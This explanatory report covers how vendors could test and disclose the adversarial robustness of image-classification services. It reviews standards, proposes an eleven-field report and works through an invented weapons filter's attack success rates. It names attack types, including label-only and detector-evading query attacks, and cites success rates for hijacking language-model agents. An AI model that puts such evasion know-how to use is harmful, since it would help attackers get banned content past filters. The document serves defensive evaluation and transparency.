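The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers ways to measure the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a 2021 technical report, gives an overview. Part 2, from 2023, covers formal methods, which use mathematical proof. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI)*, the European record for Part 2, describes its subject as how to select, apply and manage these methods. Formal methods can establish what AESIA calls the maximum stable space, the size of the region in which a network's classification stays the same. A certified radius is one way to express this size.

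The draft of Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* covers statistical methods. The ballot on it ran until 27 April 2026, according to ETUC. The draft says these methods allow a wide exploration of possible inputs and can reinforce any other assessment. Testers can use sampling to estimate how often a system fails on inputs of a given kind, even when the network is too large to verify by proof. But a low failure rate on random samples doesn't rule out an adversarial example that an attacker could find by searching.

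These documents help a tester choose a method. They are voluntary unless a customer makes them binding by contract. Their stated scopes cover assessment but not publication.

NIST's 2025 terminology guide, by Vassilev and colleagues, is also voluntary. It classifies attacks and defences under common names, so a vendor can tell buyers, for example, that it tested against evasion but not poisoning attacks. The guide also includes advice on mitigation, but it sets no pass mark and does not require vendors to disclose results.

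ETSI, a third European standards organisation, has a standard on securing AI, EN 304 223. *ETSI EN 304 223 Securing AI* (2026), a summary by the consultancy Management Solutions, lists measures that include monitoring logs, performance and anomalies, and giving staff regularly updated, role-specific training on AI security. Good logs would help a vendor notice an attack that makes many queries. However, a vendor could do all of this without measuring how often attacks succeed.

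| Document | Subject | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 | Levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity; resistance to attacks | Yes, for high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | No; work began in August 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity, including adversarial testing | No, but it could give a presumption of conformity |
| AESIA's guide | Choosing and documenting robustness metrics | No |
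| ISO/IEC 24029 series | Methods for assessing neural networks | No, unless a contract requires it |
| NIST's terminology guide | Names for attacks and defences | No |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Security practices for AI | No, unless a contract requires it |

### What can outsiders see?

Article 13 won't make robustness results public, even after the Act's duties take effect. The instructions for use accompany the system, so they go to the organisation that deploys it. The article gives no right to see those instructions to a traveller whose face a border system fails to recognise, or to a researcher who wants to compare vendors.

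Enforcement will make some information public. The Commission's AI Office supervises certain systems, including those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Under the 2026 amendment, the office must publish its decisions in enforcement proceedings, including the names of the parties, the main content and any penalty. It must also protect confidential information, so readers might learn that a vendor's measures were inadequate without seeing the attack results.

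For now, much of the public evidence on image services comes from outsiders. Academic researchers produced the attack results for Clarifai, Google, Imagga, Baidu and Tencent given in earlier sections. They report the attacker's access and the size of the changes to the images, which makes their results more informative than a general assurance of security. But they had to pay for queries, couldn't see whether a service had a detector, and mostly tested untargeted attacks on everyday photographs.

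A vendor could avoid most of these limits by testing its own model. It can run queries without paying list prices, use the kinds of images its customers care about, and give testers full details of its defences. It also knows when it has replaced the model, whereas an outside result may describe a version that no longer exists. Amazon and Google already publish their price per query. If a buyer also knew an attack's success rate at each number of queries for the same service, they could estimate the cost of an attack.

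Developers of language models have come closer to this. Some system cards that AI laboratories publish with new models give attack success by number of attempts, similar to a success curve for a query attack. These results usually concern jailbreaks or hidden instructions, so they have no perturbation budget, and they don't describe how an image classifier would behave.

Results pooled over many attempts are harder to use. In the Gray Swan competition described earlier, about 3.2% of the attempts to hijack AI agents succeeded, averaged over many models and people with different skills. If every attempt independently had a 3.2% chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once within 22 attempts. In practice, a skilled attacker facing the weakest model might need only a few attempts, while a beginner facing the strongest might need hundreds. A buyer choosing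 one of those models needs separate results for each model, reported at several numbers of attempts.

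## What should a robustness report for a deployed model include?

A buyer wants to know how often an attacker would succeed against the service as the buyer will use it, and how many honest users the defences would inconvenience. No existing template includes everything needed to work this out. Eleven fields would be enough, and most come from proposals by researchers and standards bodies.

### Existing proposals

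*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers publish a one- or two-page record with each model, giving the model's version, intended use, test data and performance for different groups of people. The record has no section on attacks, which the paper leaves to separate adversarial testing.

*FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018) proposed a similar document for a whole AI service, with a question about adversarial attacks. Its sample answer, for an invented fingerprint-checking company, names two kinds of attack, cites a paper for the method and concludes, "Our service passed these tests." The answer gives no success rate, number of queries or pass mark, so a buyer learns almost nothing from it. Fact sheets describe services rather than models, which is an advantage for someone buying a deployed filter, although *EvalCards* (2025),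 a proposal for general-purpose models, objects to this.

The best technical advice is in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, by Nicholas Carlini and eight others. They wrote it for people who publish defences, not for vendors, and warn that their checklist is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a good evaluation.

The newest proposal is a July 2026 NIST draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026). It offers voluntary templates that NIST hopes will become an international standard. The basic model template requires only identifying details and makes evaluation optional, though a more detailed version recommends it. The templates cover a model alone, without filters or other parts of the service, because documentation of whole systems is less mature. NIST is preparing a companion draft on testing.

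### Identifying the tested system

A report should give the model's version number so that readers can check whether it describes the model now deployed. Mitchell and colleagues describe a toxic-comment classifier whose first version did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and whose fifth treated them much more evenly. A report on one version would mislead users of the other. The report also needs its own version number, since the vendor may correct it while the model stays the same.

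Arnold and colleagues also say that vendors may add results to a fact sheet but never remove them. This stops a vendor from deleting a bad result when a better one arrives, but not from leaving it out in the first place.

The report should also state whether testers attacked the model alone or the full service. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), Nolte, Rateike and Finck read the Act as requiring vendors to assess each component separately and then combine the results. Separate results help to locate a weakness but can't replace a test of the full service. A vendor that relies on a detector should therefore test the service with and without it. The result without the detector applies to an attacker who evades it or owns the device the model runs on.

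### Describing the attacker

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* argues that a claim of robustness may be impossible to disprove without a stated threat model. "Robust to adversarial attacks" is one such claim. A tester could disprove a more specific claim, such as that an attacker who sees only labels will get at most 15% of banned pictures through within 100 uploads.

The vendor should state the attacker's goal, the feedback the attacker receives and what the attacker doesn't know. Under the same guidelines, a secret is acceptable only if the vendor can easily replace it and attackers can't extract it by querying the service. The random salt in Blacklight's hashes probably qualifies, but a fixed random number added to every score doesn't, because an attacker can find it by comparing the output with the expected score.

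The U.S. Chamber of Commerce has asked NIST to distinguish the evaluator's purpose from the threat model. This is sensible because two teams can assume the same attacker and get very different results if one wants to reassure customers and the other wants to break the service.

Vendors should state the perturbation and query budgets they used and explain why they chose them. The query budgets should range from about 20, which is enough for the fastest attacks, to the tens of thousands that *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* describes for slower ones.

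At least one attack must be designed to break the specific defence the vendor uses. Ali and colleagues found weaknesses in detectors whose developers had claimed 100% robustness. The 2019 guidelines recommend a short table of varied attacks, each tuned to the defence, over a long table of similar ones. They also recommend including a label-only attack, because a defence is less likely to block it by accident. This does not hold for randomised defences, so a vendor that adds noise should include an attack built for noisy answers, such as PopSkipJump.

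### Reporting the results

The report should give attack success rates at several query counts, with 95% intervals. Mitchell and colleagues also ask developers to break results down by group. Breaking down attack success rates is just as useful, because the average can be low even when one kind of picture, or one group of faces, is much easier to attack.

The vendor must measure errors on normal inputs with every defence switched on. Carlini and Wagner point out that a detector with 60% accuracy could be very useful if it never flagged a normal image, or useless if it caught attacks by flagging many normal images too. If customers can adjust the detector's threshold, they also need a curve showing how the rates of missed attacks and false alarms change with it.

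Nolte and colleagues warn that the choice of accuracy metric can make a model look more robust than it is. If one uploaded picture in 1,000 is banned, a filter that accepts everything is 99.9% accurate, and an attack that gets every banned picture through can lower a filter's accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. The vendor should therefore report errors on banned and allowed pictures separately.

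If the model has certificates, the report should give the norm, the radius and the certified accuracy. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* notes that such proofs usually cover only the examples tested, so the vendor should say whether the live service also certifies new uploads. A vendor without certificates should write "none", so that readers don't mistake its test results for proof of robustness.

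### Testers, retests and remaining weaknesses

Tramèr and colleagues circumvented thirteen defences that had all passed their own developers' tests. A buyer therefore needs to know who tested the service, who paid the testers, how long they had and what they knew about it.

AESIA lists retraining, other changes to the model, and a move to a new context as reasons to update the documentation. Vendors should also update it when a stronger attack is published. The last field lists the remaining weaknesses and what users should do about them. Without it, a buyer may assume that the tests covered every kind of attack.

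The table separates a minimum for every vendor from additions for high-stakes uses, such as identity checks for bank accounts.

| Field | Minimum for every vendor | Addition for high-stakes uses |
|---|---|---|
| Version and date | Versions of the service and report; test dates | All earlier reports |
| Tested system | Full service or model alone | Both, and each main component |
| Attacker | Goal, feedback and knowledge | A second attacker who knows everything except replaceable secrets |
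| Budgets | Norm, ε and number of queries, with reasons | Several values of ε; changes that norms don't capture |
| Attacks | One standard label-only attack and one aimed at the defence | Attacks by two separate teams |
| Success | Rates at three or more query counts, with intervals | Results by group; at least 1,000 inputs |
| Ordinary errors | Both kinds of error, with defences on | Errors for the customers likely to suffer most |
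| Certificates | Norm, radius and certified accuracy, or "none" | Whether the live service certifies each answer |
| Testers | Names, payer and time spent | A tester that the vendor did not choose |
| Retest | Triggers and an expiry date | Pass marks set in advance, and what happens if the service misses them |
| Weaknesses | Known gaps and advice to users | Prompt notice to customers of new gaps |

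### A report for an invented filter

ListingCheck is an invented service that refuses photographs of weapons on online marketplaces. Its one-page report might look like this, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version and date | ListingCheck 4.2. Tests: 2–20 November 2026. Report 1: 25 November 2026 |
| Tested system | Full service (compression, classifier and query-history detector), and the same service without the detector |
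| Attacker | Wants a banned picture accepted. Sees only "accepted" or "refused". Knows the design but not the detector's salt, which the vendor replaces weekly |
| Budgets | L-infinity 32/255, because attackers may accept visible noise. Up to 10,000 uploads per picture, from any number of accounts |
| Attacks | DPAttack, RayS, HopSkipJump adapted with OARS, a transfer attack, and a new attack written to evade this detector |
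| Success | See the next table. 500 banned pictures that the filter normally refuses. Two people checked that the weapon was still recognisable |
| Ordinary errors | Accepts 60 of 1,000 unaltered banned pictures: 6% (5–8%). Refuses 100 of 10,000 unrelated allowed pictures: 1.0% (0.8–1.2%), 20 of them because of the detector. When 2,000 honest sellers each uploaded several pictures of one item, the detector refused at least one picture from 60 sellers: 3.0% (2.3–3.8%) |
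| Certificates | None |
| Testers | The vendor's team, 10 days; an outside laboratory that the vendor chose and paid, 15 days |
| Retest | After retraining, a change to the detector or publication of a stronger label-only attack; by 25 May 2027 at the latest |
| Weaknesses | Not tested: cropping, stickers and photographs of screens. An altered picture that passes once will usually pass again. Suspend accounts after repeated refusals. Do not use the filter offline |

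A picture counts as a success if any one of the attacks gets it accepted within the stated number of uploads.

| Uploads allowed | Success, full service | Success, no detector |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 of 500: 6% (4–8%) | 40 of 500: 8% (6–11%) |
| 100 | 60 of 500: 12% (9–15%) | 125 of 500: 25% (21–29%) |
| 1,000 | 110 of 500: 22% (19–26%) | 275 of 500: 55% (51–59%) |
| 10,000 | 150 of 500: 30% (26–34%) | 350 of 500: 70% (66–74%) |

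Within 100 uploads, the attacks on the full service succeeded for 16 of 200 pictures of guns, 20 of 200 pictures of knives and 24 of 100 pictures of ammunition. The 110 attacks that succeeded within 1,000 uploads had a median of 45 refused uploads each.

### How a buyer would read it

Suppose a marketplace receives 50 banned pictures a day, along with five pictures of one item from each of 10,000 honest sellers. The classifier alone would refuse about 400 honest pictures (0.8% of 50,000), and the detector would refuse at least one picture from each of about 300 sellers. If those refusals don't overlap, the marketplace should expect at least 700 wrong refusals a day. The 1.0% error rate would predict only about 500 because it was measured on unrelated pictures, while each of these sellers uploads similar ones.

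Ordinary errors would let through about three of the 50 banned pictures. If ten sellers a day each tried up to 100 altered versions of a refused picture, about one would succeed, so attacks would cause fewer misses than ordinary errors. However, a successful attacker could post the same altered picture repeatedly. If the marketplace suspended accounts after ten refusals, a typical successful attack of up to 1,000 uploads would use five accounts.

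A marketplace whose main problem is ammunition sellers should use the 24% rate for that category, which is double the average. That rate is based on only 100 pictures, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 33%.

A company that wants to build the filter into a phone app should look at the column without the detector, because the phone's owner can try as many pictures as they like. The rate in that column is 70% or more, so the company should choose another product.

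The vendor could truthfully advertise that ListingCheck "blocks 94% of attacks", because that is the rate for 20 uploads. With the full table, a buyer can see that the rate falls to 70% for 10,000 uploads, or 30% without the detector.

### What different readers need

A lay buyer needs the intended use, the expiry date, the ordinary errors, the advice and one plain sentence about attacks. For ListingCheck, that sentence could be "If an attacker can upload 100 altered versions of each banned picture, about 12 in every 100 pictures that we normally refuse will get through."

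The buyer's security team also needs the success table, the number of refused uploads and the assumptions about the attacker. The team can use these to decide when to suspend an account and which logs to watch. It should know which settings the testers used, since a customer who relaxes the detector's threshold will not get the same results.

To check the reported numbers, an auditor needs the test images, the attack code and settings, a record of every query and response, and access to the exact model version tested. The auditor should also see the attacks that failed and any results the vendor left out.

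Amironesei and Dunietz suggest separate versions for different audiences but note that each version adds work. A vendor could instead publish one page, give customers a technical annex and keep the evidence for auditors.

### Does disclosure help attackers?

Amironesei and Dunietz acknowledge that evaluation results can help attackers as well as buyers. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* gives the usual reply, Kerckhoffs' principle, which says that security shouldn't rely on a secret design. This reply is convincing for the success table, because an attacker can find out for a few cents that a filter sometimes fails, and a percentage doesn't show how to alter a picture.

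The case for publishing is weaker for attack code and successful adversarial images, which criminals could use immediately. A vendor can often fix an ordinary software bug before anyone publishes the details, but making a model harder to fool may take months of retraining, and some adversarial examples will remain. Tiered disclosure avoids much of this risk if the public page gives success rates and only auditors receive the code and images.

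Tiered reporting has weaknesses. An attacker can become a customer, so the customers' annex can't include anything dangerous. A seller whose pictures the filter wrongly refuses, or a researcher who doubts the results, would see only the public page. A vendor could also withhold an embarrassing result by calling it sensitive. A sensible rule would let vendors withhold an attack's method but require them to report its success rate.

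### What if vendors aim for the published numbers?

Arnold and colleagues want standards bodies and others to set the metrics and test conditions, so that vendors can't choose flattering ones. But vendors can then tailor their models to the test. For example, ListingCheck's developers could train the model against DPAttack at 32/255 and improve the results in their table without making other attacks harder. The 2019 guidelines warn that testing a model with the attack it was trained against is likely to overestimate its robustness.

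A test with a fixed core and a hidden part that varies would limit how much vendors could tune their models to it. Every vendor would run the same standard attacks, and an outside tester would add an attack and a set of images that the vendor hadn't seen. If the attack success rate fell sharply on the core but not on the hidden part, the vendor had probably tuned its model to the test. However, hidden parts would vary in difficulty, so buyers could compare vendors only on the core.

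Mitchell and colleagues doubt that anyone can standardise model cards enough to prevent misleading ones, and also recommend third-party audits. Arnold and colleagues expect outside certification only for the highest-stakes uses. They compare it to the US rule that children's products must pass tests at an approved laboratory, and warn that compulsory outside checks could hold back a young industry if its requirements are still immature.

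Independent testing doesn't guarantee a strong test either. A laboratory that the vendor chooses and pays may want to be hired again, and 15 days of work may not match what a patient attacker can do. Skilled testers may also be scarce. In 2019, Carlini and his co-authors counted only one paper that re-examined existing defences for every ten that proposed new ones.

### Can small vendors afford it?

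The ListingCheck test could take up to 40 million queries, because four of its attacks each use up to 10,000 queries on each of 500 pictures, both with and without the detector. At a list price of $1 per 1,000 queries, that would cost $40,000. A minimum test with two attacks, 200 pictures and 1,000 queries per picture needs at most 400,000 queries, which would cost $400. A vendor testing its own service pays only for computing, which should cost less.

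Staff time would probably cost more than the queries, but a vendor needs less of it than outside researchers do because it already has a working system. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the defences they studied as attacking them, according to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. AI agents can also now write some of the attacks.

The cheaper test is less precise, but even a rough success rate is far more informative than "passed". A small vendor that builds on another company's model could also attach that company's report. It would still have to test the combined service, because safe components can form an unsafe system, as Arnold and colleagues note.

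### Can buyers compare reports, and how long do they last?

A 12% success rate against a weapons filter is not equivalent to a 12% success rate against a face check, even if both tests used the same attack. Tamponi and colleagues therefore propose general standards for shared terms and more specific standards for each field of use.

The NIST draft lets anyone write a "profile", which adds fields to a template or makes optional ones mandatory but can't weaken its requirements. A group of marketplaces could write a profile for upload filters that required an evaluation and fixed the budgets, query counts and core attacks. The profile would also have to add fields for the detector and the rest of the service. Buyers could then compare two weapons filters if the vendors tested them on the same pictures. It would still be hard to compare a weapons filter with a nudity filter.

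Robustness reports also go out of date, which is a harder problem to solve. Amironesei and Dunietz observe that a more detailed document is harder to keep current, so a vendor might rerun the standard attacks automatically with each release and repeat the slower adaptive tests twice a year. Tamponi and colleagues propose a shared, regularly updated collection of test methods, where vendors could add new methods and report what they had learned. That would spread news of a better attack faster than a formal standard could.

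Even so, someone may publish a better attack long before the report expires. If the service hasn't changed, a buyer can treat the reported attack success rate as a rough minimum, because attackers can still use all the testers' methods.
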